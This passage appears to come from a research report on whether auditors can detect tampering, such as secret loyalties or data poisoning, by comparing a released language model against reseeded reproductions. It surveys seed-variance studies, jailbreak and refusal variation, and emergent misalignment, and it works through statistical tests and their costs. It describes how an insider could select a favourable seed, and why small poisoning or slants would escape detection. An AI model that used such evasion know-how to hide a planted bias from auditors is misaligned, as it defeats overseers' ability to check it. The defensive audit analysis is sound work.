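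On one task, recognising paraphrases, the scores had a standard deviation of 6.1 points when the starting weights and the data order both varied. Fixing the starting weights reduced it only to 5.8 points, and fixing the data order only to 5.9, so a second team that copied just one of them would have removed little of the spread. On a task with 67,000 training examples instead of 3,700, the standard deviation with both varying was only 0.28 points. Much of the variation on the three smaller datasets came from failed runs, which did little better than always guessing the most common answer.

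Jordan later confirmed that this instability was real and specific to the large model. Over a thousand fine-tunings on the paraphrase task, the genuine standard deviation was 2.08 points for the large BERT and 0.21 for the smaller one. Other researchers have traced such failures to details of the training recipe and reduced them, for example by raising the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) gradually at the start. A second team should therefore copy those details exactly, because a less stable recipe would add avoidable differences between honest models.

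Jordan's image classifiers suggest why fixing part of the randomness achieves so little. In one experiment, Jordan gave two runs identical seeds but multiplied a single weight in one of them by 1.001 near the start. After long training, the two models disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for runs with entirely different seeds. In short runs, the change had less effect than a new seed. Srivastava and her colleagues found that switching chips changed a model far less than reshuffling its data, but Jordan's result suggests that small differences like these can grow if training is long enough. A replay that differs slightly from the original early on might therefore end up no closer to it than a reseeded run.

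Dodge and colleagues also found that some starting weights and data orders gave consistently better scores than others on the same task. They recommended that developers start many runs and stop the unpromising ones early. An insider could similarly run the official recipe twenty times, changing only the seed, and release the model that treats the principal most favourably. If this trait follows a bell curve across seeds, the released model will on average lie about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean.

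Each of those twenty runs is honest, so the released model falls within the normal variation between seeds, and retraining with a new seed will rarely give strong evidence against it. Replaying the original run will reproduce the model exactly. However, selecting a run this way can't produce a stronger slant than honest training sometimes does, so it won't give the insider a password-triggered backdoor or a model with an elaborate plan. To prevent this selection, the developer would have to commit to the data and the seed before training starts.

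### Scores and single answers in newer models

Newer experiments have compared individual answers as well as total scores. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an improved version of BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.07 points across seeds, yet pairs of models gave different answers to 4% of the examples. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the standard deviation was 0.24 points and pairs disagreed on about 5% of the examples.

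Some tasks were far less stable. On COPA, a small test of cause and effect, accuracy had a standard deviation of 12.8 points, and pairs of models disagreed on almost a third of the questions. Models generally gave more consistent answers on tasks with more training data, but results on two tasks with large training sets still varied considerably.

The choice of fine-tuning seed can also have a large effect on models much bigger than RoBERTa-large. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training sets and recipes, they repeated one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that they had tested, and they had to withdraw five conclusions they had already written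 down.

Three runs are too few to estimate a seed spread well. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7. If 4.4 is about right, they would need around 11 runs of each recipe to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points, and around 40 to detect one of 3.2. They could not do that many. They could still detect one effect of 6.9 points because they had measured it across 15 separately trained models. An auditor with only one original can't average in this way. More reproductions would improve the estimate of the seed spread but would not make the spread smaller.

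Other behaviours hardly changed with the seed. All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, with typical chains of reasoning of 132, 148 and 152 words. But 10%, 41% and 3% of their answers did not follow the requested format. In one configuration, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that the model labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead.

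The contrast probably arose because every reasoning example in the training data was in Greek, while the training did less to determine the choice between "true" and "unknown" in doubtful cases. Stable behaviours are much more useful for a comparison. If honest models always reason in Greek, an original that switches to English whenever a certain company comes up would stand out, whereas an original that answers "unknown" too often might do so only because of its seed.

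### Refusals

A model's behaviour matters more to an audit than its test scores, and since 2025 several teams have measured how behaviour varies with the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models on harmless instructions, ran each fine-tuning with five seeds, and gave the resulting models 440 unsafe requests. Such fine-tuning often makes a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and it did so here every time. In the most extreme case, a model with a billion weights complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another.

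Part of that gap arises because chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time. With 440 requests and a compliance rate near 78%, this randomness adds a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and the highest and lowest of five identical models would typically differ by up to about 5 points. The observed gap of 9 points is well above that, although it is the largest of many comparisons. Auditors can reduce this noise by asking each question several times, or remove it by comparing the probabilities directly.

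*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports smaller gaps for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned with two seeds under three recipes. At matching stages of training, the share of political requests that the models refused differed by at most 4.1 points between seeds, and the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests by at most 2.3. Refusals of harmless requests varied more, by up to 8 points on XSTest, a set of innocent questions that sound dangerous. The researchers' deliberate changes to the training data had much larger effects than the seed. By the same logic, heavy poisoning of the training data could stand out in a comparison where subtle poisoning would not.

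The largest experiment of this kind gives the most encouraging result for a comparison. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 pretrained models with a billion weights each and gave each one the same safety training in two separate runs, changing only the order of the examples. They then tested every model on 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts that use a trick to get a harmful request past a model's refusals, and collected 20 answers per jailbreak from each model.

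A prompt's failure rate is how often a model failed to refuse it. After a correction for the randomness of the answers, these rates had a correlation of 0.984 across prompts between two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. The models differed a little more on which prompts worked best. Of the prompts that got past one model at least 90% of the time, 75% did the same with the other, and the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs. With a new pretraining seed, the correlation between failure rates fell to 0.811.

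Fine-tuning seeds mattered much less here than in McCoy and colleagues' experiment, where the models also shared their pretrained weights. One possible reason is that safety training includes many jailbreaks and so teaches the behaviour that the test measures, while MNLI contains little that would teach BERT to notice a swapped subject and object. If so, behaviour that the fine-tuning data address directly will vary little between seeds, and behaviour they leave out will vary more. For example, a developer's data probably include many examples of refusing to help with weapons but very few of how to treat a particular politician.

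Chang and colleagues left out the reinforcement-learning stages of the recipe they followed, where seeds might matter more. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so a small early difference between two runs changes what each run learns from next. If one run happens to produce a trick that earns high scores, further training will reinforce it, while another run may never produce it.

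### Misalignment that appears under some seeds

A seed might also determine whether a model develops emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated such fine-tuning on 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion weights, using several seeds. Only two of the 12 showed the effect consistently across seeds. Larger models were more susceptible, and stopping the fine-tuning earlier often prevented the effect.

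Emergent misalignment can look like sabotage when an auditor compares two models. The auditor might find that the original gives malicious advice on many subjects while a reproduction, fine-tuned on the same data, does not. With some models, the seed could be enough to explain the difference, even if nobody tampered with the original.

Chance may have less influence than this suggests. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes an attempt to change the outcome of one narrow fine-tuning by varying the learning schedule, which controls how strongly each step changes the weights. The researchers looked for runs that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned on other questions, and found no strong examples. In that case, learning the task and becoming misaligned seemed to go together. But the experiment covered a single fine-tuning task and varied the schedule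 rather than the seed alone, so it doesn't show how often honest runs of other recipes would differ. To find out for a suspect fine-tuning, an auditor would need to repeat it with several seeds, starting from the same pretrained model, and count how many of the resulting models misbehave. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so this is one of the few cases where an auditor could do dozens of honest runs.

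## How far language models diverge when the pretraining seed changes

Repeating pretraining dozens of times is affordable only for small language models, but researchers have done it often enough to show how much models differ when only the seed changes. The size of the difference depends heavily on the measure. Two such models usually get nearly the same score on a test, but they often answer individual questions differently and give different probabilities for the next word.

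### Accuracy, agreement and KL divergence

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right:

accuracy = correct answers / all questions

Two models that each get 60 of 100 questions right have the same accuracy, 60%, but the questions they got right may not be the same 60.

Agreement is the share of questions to which two models give the same answer:

agreement = matching answers / all questions

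The two models that score 60% could give the same answer to all 100 questions, or to as few as 20.

Some answers match by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models' answers would match if each model kept its own mix of answers but assigned them to the questions at random. If two models each answer "yes" to 90% of the questions on a yes-or-no test, they would match by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they actually match on 91%, κ is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. On a test with four options that each model picks equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so agreement of only 62.5% gives the same κ.

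KL divergence compares the probabilities behind the answers. If one model gives each possible next token s the probability p(s) and the other gives it q(s), then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) × ln( p(s) / q(s) )

where the sum runs over all tokens and the natural logarithm gives a result in nats. Suppose only two tokens are possible. One model gives them 80% and 20%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09 nats, even though both models prefer the same token. Researchers average this over many positions in a text to get a figure in nats per token.

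KL divergence also shows how easily someone could tell which model wrote a text. At 0.1 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens is typically about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as probable under the model that wrote it as under the other. Honest runs differ by more than 0.1 nats per token in the experiments below, so a page of text should be enough for auditors to tell any two models apart, and being able to do so is not in itself a reason for suspicion.

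### Twenty-five BERTs

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT 25 times, with new starting weights and a new data order each time. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,728 TPU-hours. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task. This let them compare pairs of models from the same pretraining run with pairs from different runs, with the fine-tuning seed differing within every pair.

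| Test | Agreement, same pretraining run | Agreement, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, which asks whether a text is positive or negative | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| MNLI, the sentence-inference task | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, questions on which the word-overlap shortcut fails | 88.3% | 81.9% |
| RTE, a smaller inference task | 74.3% | 73.0% |

A new pretraining seed raised disagreement from 6.4% to 9.9% on MNLI and from 11.7% to 18.1% on the difficult HANS questions. Both increases are about 55%, so sharing the pretrained model would remove only about a third of the disagreement between two reseeded BERTs. The rest comes from fine-tuning. This fits McCoy and colleagues' earlier finding that a hundred fine-tunings of a single BERT could learn very different rules.

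Accuracy on the difficult HANS questions varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed, even though the models performed about the same on MNLI.

### Fifty Pythias

Unlike BERT, which mostly served as a starting point for narrow classifiers, the Pythia models generate text, as today's chatbots do. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 pretraining runs to five existing Pythia models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run used the same collection of English documents and lasted 143,000 steps.

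At each model size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, but the models agreed much less on individual answers. When Van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of the first seed, agreement (κ) settled at around 0.5. It had been higher, at about 0.7, after only 1,000 steps, when the models were just beginning to do better than guessing. The researchers suspect that the models all defaulted to the same wrong answers at that stage.

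Stable accuracy and moderate agreement are compatible because most of the differences cancel out. Suppose a test has n questions, and for a share d of them, one of two runs is right and the other wrong. If these differences are independent of each other, Jordan's formula for sampling noise gives accuracy a standard deviation of

√( d / 2n ).

With 2,000 questions and d = 30%, this is 0.87 percentage points. The two models differ on 600 questions, but their scores will usually be within a point or two of each other. An auditor who compares only total scores would miss nearly all of these differences, along with any tampering that similarly changed individual answers but barely moved the total.

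Two of the fifty runs, both with 410 million weights, were clear outliers. Their accuracy fell more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and they were the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error during training. Nobody had tampered with them, but comparing a deployed model from a run like this with an ordinary reproduction could easily cause a false alarm.

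The developer's training log would help because it would show the spike. Statistics computed from the weights also showed, well before their test scores fell, that the two runs were going wrong. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

### Where the probabilities differ

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between PolyPythias runs throughout training. They used five seeds at each size and 4,662 tokens sampled from text the models had not trained on.

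For about the first 16 steps, the models trained with different seeds gave every token nearly the same probability, so their predictions were similar. Between steps 16 and 256, they learned how common each word is but made almost no use of context, and their predictions became even more similar. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context and their predictions diverged sharply, although each model was still getting better at predicting text. After that, their predictions slowly became more similar again.

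Across seeds, larger models converged faster in this last phase. The smallest models barely converged and ended about as far apart as they were before training. The result for the 410-million-weight model may understate how similar normal runs become, because one of the five seeds was an outlier with a loss spike.

Divergence depended heavily on the kind of word. Models from different seeds came to agree on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but stayed further apart on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. For nouns, including names, the 410-million-weight models ended no closer together than they had started. Among the sampled tokens that Fehlauer and colleagues list, the divergence was about 0.05 for "oration", a word ending that the preceding letters nearly determine, about 0.41 for tokens in the middle of the ranking, and 2.87 for the fragment "LEY".

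Tampering that made a model loyal to a politician or a company would mostly affect text about particular names and events, where untampered models differ most from seed to seed. An auditor who measured seed variation on ordinary text would average over many easily predicted words and underestimate the variation on text about names and events. The auditor might then mistake normal variation in text about the politician for tampering.

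*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimated typical distances between models from the probabilities the models assigned to 10,000 texts. Pythia models with 410 million weights and different seeds were about 0.11 to 0.12 bits per byte apart, or roughly 0.3 nats per token if a token averages four bytes.

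| Comparison | KL divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Same run, 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01 |
| Different seeds | 0.12 |
| 410 million and 1 billion weights | 0.28 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after rounding the weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |

The last two rows are medians over many other models, so they are only roughly comparable with the rest. Companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and the last row suggests this could change the model's probabilities more than a new seed does. Auditors should therefore compare both models at the same numerical precision.

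Kishino and colleagues also found that the distance between seeds varied little, with a standard deviation of only 0.007 across pairs drawn from seven seeds. A pair 0.2 bits per byte apart would have stood out clearly, even though all the honest pairs differed considerably. But they excluded the two runs with loss spikes, so the figure covers only smooth runs.

### Equal loss, different predictions

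Developers usually follow a pretraining run through its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss means better prediction. Changing the seed hardly affects the loss. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation across seeds of 0.0027 nats per token. *SPICE* (2026) cites an experiment with 134-million-weight models in which the standard deviation was at most 0.011.

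*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on each of three separately drawn samples of a billion tokens. The losses were around 3, and their standard deviation was between 0.0002 and 0.003, depending on the settings. If replacing all the documents changes the loss so little, 250 poisoned documents could easily change it too little for an auditor to notice.

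Two models can have the same loss and still make very different predictions, because loss is an average. Suppose a text has two positions with two possible tokens at each. Model A gives the correct token a probability of 80% at the first position and 20% at the second, while model B gives it 20% and then 80%. Both have a loss of 0.92, but they disagree on the more likely token at both positions, and the KL divergence between them is 0.83.

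Averaging the two models shows how much they differ. Averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 100% produces a combined model that gives each token 50%. Its loss is 0.69, which is 0.22 lower than that of either model. This gap of 0.22 equals the KL divergence from the combined model to each of the originals. For real language models too, the drop in loss from averaging them this way equals the average KL divergence from the combined model to its members, so identical models would gain nothing.

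In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) averaged the outputs of models with 300 million weights that differed only in their seeds, to get better predictions from limited data. Their fitted curves give a loss of about 3.60 for a single model and 3.34 for the average of a very large number of them, a gain of 0.26. The seed had far less effect on the loss itself. Across three seeds, the researchers' estimate of the lowest loss that ever larger single models could reach varied by at most 0.02. Models with similar losses were therefore making substantially different predictions. However, these models trained repeatedly on only 200 million tokens, and models with more data would probably differ less.

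### Using the same seed again

As part of their work on refusals, Chang and colleagues tested whether an auditor could avoid all this variation by reusing the original seed, even without an exact replay. They pretrained a model with a billion weights twice more from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. Only the hardware, the software and the rounding errors differed.

After the same safety training as before, the prompt-by-prompt failure rates for this dataset had a correlation of 0.985 between models built on a single pretraining run and 0.814 between models from different pretraining seeds. The correlation between models from repeated runs of the same seed was only 0.844, so repeating the seed removed less than a fifth of the difference that a new seed causes. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the data order, had no detectable effect.

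An approximate replay of a language model's full pretraining run ended up nearly as different from the original as a run with a new seed. Jordan's experiment had found a similar result for image classifiers after changing a single weight. Auditors therefore need either a replay that matches exactly or checks on short stretches of training.

When Chang and colleagues changed the pretraining data as well as the seed, the average correlation between models' refusal patterns over 25 collections of data fell only from 0.811 to 0.779. A second team that gathered its own pretraining data would therefore add little to the variation in these patterns that a new seed already causes. The data had more effect on how often models refused overall, accounting for about half of the variance between models, so an auditor using a rebuild should put more weight on the pattern of refusals than on their total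 number. However, all these models had the same safety training, and a second team that also wrote its own fine-tuning data would probably see larger differences.

### Does the spread shrink with scale?

In theory, larger models should differ less. A language model learns to imitate the probabilities with which words follow each other in its data, so if training worked perfectly, every run would arrive at the same probabilities. Larger models come closer to this ideal, and Fehlauer and colleagues found that they become similar to each other faster.

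*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) gives similar evidence from the PolyPythias models' attention, which is how much they draw on each part of a text when processing it. The agreement between one seed and the average of the other nine rose from 0.78 at 14 million weights to 0.95 at 160 million. It was 0.94 at 410 million, so it may have levelled off. Models with similar attention may still give different answers.

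Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights each, using the design of Meta's Llama 2, on 210 billion tokens, and changed only the starting weights.

| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 points |
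| MMLU, exam questions in a fill-in form | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.12 points |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 points |
| HumanEval, programming | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 points |
| COPA, cause and effect | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 points |

These differences are small, especially on the long tests. But 7-billion-weight models with similar scores can still answer many questions differently, just as small models can. The formula above gives the ARC-Challenge figure if pairs of models differ on about 18% of the questions and those differences are independent.

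The probabilities that the models gave to their answers varied less across seeds than their accuracy did. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation was 0.3% of the average for the probabilities and 2.2% for accuracy. An auditor with access to the probabilities could therefore detect smaller shifts on such tests.

Other experiments suggest that variation between seeds depends at least as much on the test as on the size of the model. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes eight pretraining runs of a 1.3-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens. HellaSwag scores were fairly stable, as in Madaan and colleagues' experiments, but accuracy on other tests varied greatly, even when the data order stayed the same. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds gave average scores between 54.0 and 54.5 on a broad set of tasks, but their grammar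 test scores differed by up to 1.6 points.

In the sizes that Chang and colleagues tested, larger models from different pretraining seeds showed little sign of converging in their refusals. The correlation was 0.784 at 150 million weights, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at a billion, so any trend is slow.

The theoretical argument is also weaker for the behaviour that matters most to an audit. More data and larger models should make honest runs more alike first on subjects the data cover thoroughly. A question about how to advise a minister's aide during a disputed election may have few close parallels in any training set. The average divergence on ordinary text could therefore shrink considerably while models still differed on such questions.

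No developer appears to have published repeated pretraining runs of a frontier model, and the obvious reason is cost. Each of the ten 7-billion-weight runs took about 15,000 hours on an A100, an Nvidia AI chip, according to Chang and colleagues. Leading developers use thousands of times as much computation for a single model. Even in ordinary research, repeated seeds are uncommon for models with a few billion weights, according to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026). That paper's experiments used three seeds for models of up to 3.1 billion weights. With one experimental setting, training failed under one seed and succeeded under the other two.

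Developers might be able to estimate part of the spread from a single run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained ten models with a billion weights from different starting weights, and another ten with different data orders. When a test's scores varied a lot between these runs, they usually also fluctuated between the last saved versions of a single run. This fluctuation accounted for 82% of the variance between tests in noise from starting weights, and 86% in noise from data order. A developer that kept those saved versions could identify naturally unstable scores from them without retraining.

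Comparing checkpoints from the same run would not show how far apart two separate runs end up. In measurements by Kishino and colleagues, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart in the same run differed by about a tenth as much as models trained with different seeds. An auditor who used the smaller difference as the limit for untampered models would flag practically all of them.

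## Testing whether the original lies outside the seed spread

After measuring a behaviour in the original and the reproductions, auditors need a rule for deciding when the original is too far from the reproductions to be an honest run. The rule has to account for random variation in the training of every model, including the original, and in the prompts and answers.

### The parts of a measured score

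Suppose the behaviour is how often a model recommends a certain company's products. The score of run i is the share of prompts on which it does so, and it has three parts:

score_i = μ + s_i + e_i

Here μ is the average score the training procedure would produce over a very large number of seeds. The seed effect s_i is how far run i lies from that average, and the sampling error e_i comes from using only m prompts and from the randomness of the answers. The terms s_i and e_i correspond, respectively, to the genuine differences and the sampling noise that Jordan separated for image classifiers.

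Let σ_s² be the variance of the seed effects and σ_p² the variance of the noise in the answer to a single prompt. Averaging over m prompts divides the noise by m, so an honest run's score has a variance of σ_s² + σ_p²/m. The auditors train n reproductions and subtract their average score from the original's. Averaging divides the reproductions' variance by n, and the variances of independent quantities add up, so

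Var(original − average reproduction) = (σ_s² + σ_p²/m) × (1 + 1/n).

All models should get the same prompts. A prompt that makes every model recommend the company then raises all the scores equally and doesn't affect the differences between them.

In this formula, m divides only the prompt noise. Suppose honest runs recommend the company on 20% of prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points across seeds. A yes-or-no answer with a 20% chance of "yes" has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8), or 40 points. The table shows the standard deviation of the difference between an honest original and the average reproduction, in percentage points.

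| Prompts | 1 reproduction | 5 reproductions | 25 reproductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 |

Beyond about 1,000 prompts, adding more barely lowers the figure. Adding reproductions lowers it a little more, but nothing brings it below 4 points, because the original is a single run with its own seed effect.

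To use the formula, the auditors need to know σ_s, which they can't estimate from one reproduction. Suppose the original scores 12 points higher than its only reproduction on a very long test. If the seed standard deviation is 4 points, the gap is about 2.1 standard deviations of the difference between two runs, which is only mildly suspicious. If it is 1 point, the gap is 8.5 standard deviations, which chance would almost never produce. The auditors can't tell from the gap alone which value is right. They also can't use the original to estimate σ_s, because it is the model being tested, so they need at least two reproductions or an estimate of the spread from another source.

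### How far an honest run can lie from the average

Sellam and colleagues measured how gender bias varied with the seed across their 25 BERTs. They trained small classifiers on top of each BERT to work out which person a pronoun refers to, then tested the classifiers on 720 sentences about 60 occupations. As in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment with BERT, the bias score is the correlation between how a model links each occupation to gender and the actual share of women in that occupation.

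Accuracy on these sentences hardly depended on the pretraining seed, averaging 62.6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The bias scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Averaged over five classifiers per pretrained model, they had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11. When Sellam and colleagues drew groups of five classifiers at random, regardless of pretraining seed, the group averages varied by only 0.05, so most of the variation came from pretraining.

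If the seed effects follow a bell curve, the range that should contain one further honest run 95% of the time is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where s is the standard deviation observed among the n reproductions. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution. It is larger for small n, because a few runs give an unreliable estimate of the spread. The next table assumes that the auditors observe a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11 however many reproductions they train.

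| Reproductions | t | 95% range for one more honest run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.45 ± 0.55 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.45 ± 0.33 |
| 25 | 2.06 | 0.45 ± 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 0.45 ± 0.22 |

An original with a bias of 0.75 would fall outside the range for 25 reproductions, which ends at 0.68, but inside the range for five, which ends at 0.78. With three reproductions, the range reaches 1.00, the highest possible correlation, so even the most biased model possible would fall inside it.

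Even with 25 reproductions, an insider could change the model considerably without much risk of detection. If tampering added 0.23 to the original's bias, the original's own seed effect would still keep it within the range of the reproductions about half the time.

### Ranking the models

The bell curve is an assumption, and some runs described earlier do not fit it. Two of the fifty PolyPythias runs had loss spikes and ended far from the others, and the BERT models McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned seem to fall into two groups.

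A rank test avoids the assumption. The auditors put the original and its n reproductions in order of their scores. If the original is honest and its developer trained it in the same way, it is just one more run, equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. The chance that it comes out highest is therefore

p = 1 / (n + 1).

The smallest p-value that the test can give is 0.25 with three reproductions, 0.17 with five and 0.038 with 25. To reach the customary threshold of 0.05, the auditors need 19 reproductions. The 14 clean models that Berta and colleagues trained would give a minimum of 0.067.

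These figures are for a one-sided test, in which the auditors decide beforehand that only an unusually high score would be suspicious. If they would also treat an unusually low score as suspicious, the chance of a false alarm doubles, and they need 39 reproductions. A one-sided test with a threshold of 0.01 needs 99.

The rank test also doesn't measure how far the original lies from the reproductions. If the most biased of 25 reproductions scored 0.66, an original at 0.67 and an original at 0.98 would both get a p-value of 0.038. Auditors with few reproductions can treat the larger gap as stronger evidence only if they assume something about the shape of the spread.

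### Testing a thousand behaviours

Auditors looking for a secret loyalty don't know who the principal is, so they have to test many behaviours. They might measure how favourably a model treats each of a thousand politicians, companies and governments. With a significance threshold of 0.05 for each, an original with no secret loyalty would on average fall outside the seed spread on 50 of them.

Repeating the measurement, a common way to weed out such flukes, works poorly here. New prompts remove flukes caused by sampling error but leave seed effects in place. An honest original that favours a company because of its seed will favour it again on new prompts. It will probably also stand out again beside a new set of reproductions, because its weights haven't changed.

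The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With a thousand behaviours and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the p-value for each behaviour must be at most 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. A rank test needs at least 19,999 reproductions to produce a p-value that small.

The bell-curve method can work with fewer runs, but it becomes much less sensitive. With 25 reproductions, the range for the gender-bias score would widen from ±0.23 to about ±0.55. With five, it would be ±2.2, which is wider than the whole scale of a correlation. The method would also rely on the bell curve being accurate for events with a chance of 1 in 20,000, which no one can check with 25 runs.

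Auditors can keep the number of reproductions at 19 by giving each model a single overall score. For each of the 20 models, they measure how many standard deviations it lies from the other 19 on every behaviour, and take the largest deviation as its score. If the original has the highest score, the p-value is 1/20, however many behaviours they tested. But across a thousand behaviours, each reproduction will also have a large deviation somewhere by chance, and the original's score has to exceed all of theirs. The test would therefore miss a modest bias towards one company.

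A shorter list of behaviours makes the test more sensitive. An auditor who suspects three principals from the start can use a threshold of 0.05/3, or about 0.017, which a one-sided rank test can reach with 59 reproductions. The list must not depend on the original's answers, because choosing it that way is in effect testing everything and keeping the most suspicious results.

### What the reproductions would cost

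Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million and took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. It has described this as the largest known training run. At that price, the numbers of reproductions above would cost roughly the following.

| Reproductions | What they allow | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A difference, with no estimate of the seed spread | $0.5 billion |
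| 3 | A 95% range of about ±5 observed standard deviations | $1.5 billion |
| 19 | A one-sided rank test at 0.05 | $9.3 billion |
| 39 | A two-sided rank test at 0.05 | $19 billion |
| 19,999 | A one-sided rank test of each of a thousand behaviours | $9.8 trillion |

Nineteen repetitions of a training run like Grok 4's would cost almost as much as Anthropic's entire spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts at nearly $10 billion.

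A single reproduction is much easier to afford, because the second team doesn't have to repeat the research that led to the recipe. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of released models. Repeating those runs once would have added a tenth to the total, while repeating them 19 times would have cost almost twice the total. Final runs took 12% of such spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies.

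All these prices are uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their largest models. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the costs and could not attempt a reseeded run without the developer's help. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run for frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that this cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

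### Why tests for identical models flag honest runs

Existing statistical methods can detect small differences between two language models using only a few dollars' worth of answers, but they usually test whether the models are exactly the same. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) designed one for customers who pay a company to run a published model and want to know whether the company has altered the model without telling them.

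Their test assumes that the two models give every answer with the same probability, and then looks for evidence against this. It uses a similarity score for pairs of answers, for example the number of positions at which both have the same token. If the models are identical, an answer from one should on average be as similar to the other model's answers as to further answers from its own. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

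MMD = (average similarity within A's answers) + (average similarity within B's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between A's answers and B's).

Suppose model A answers a question with "yes" 60% of the time and model B does so 50% of the time, and the similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. Two answers from A match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, two from B match with probability 0.50, and one from each match with probability 0.50. The MMD is 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02. It would be zero for identical models.

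Gao and colleagues check whether an observed MMD could be due to chance by repeatedly drawing both sets of answers from the reference model and measuring how large the MMD gets. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, their test typically had a 77% chance of detecting that the model's weights had been rounded or that a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text, had been added. It had more than a 50% chance of detecting 42 steps of gentle fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The test flagged 11 of the 31 commercial services they checked that were running Meta's Llama models.

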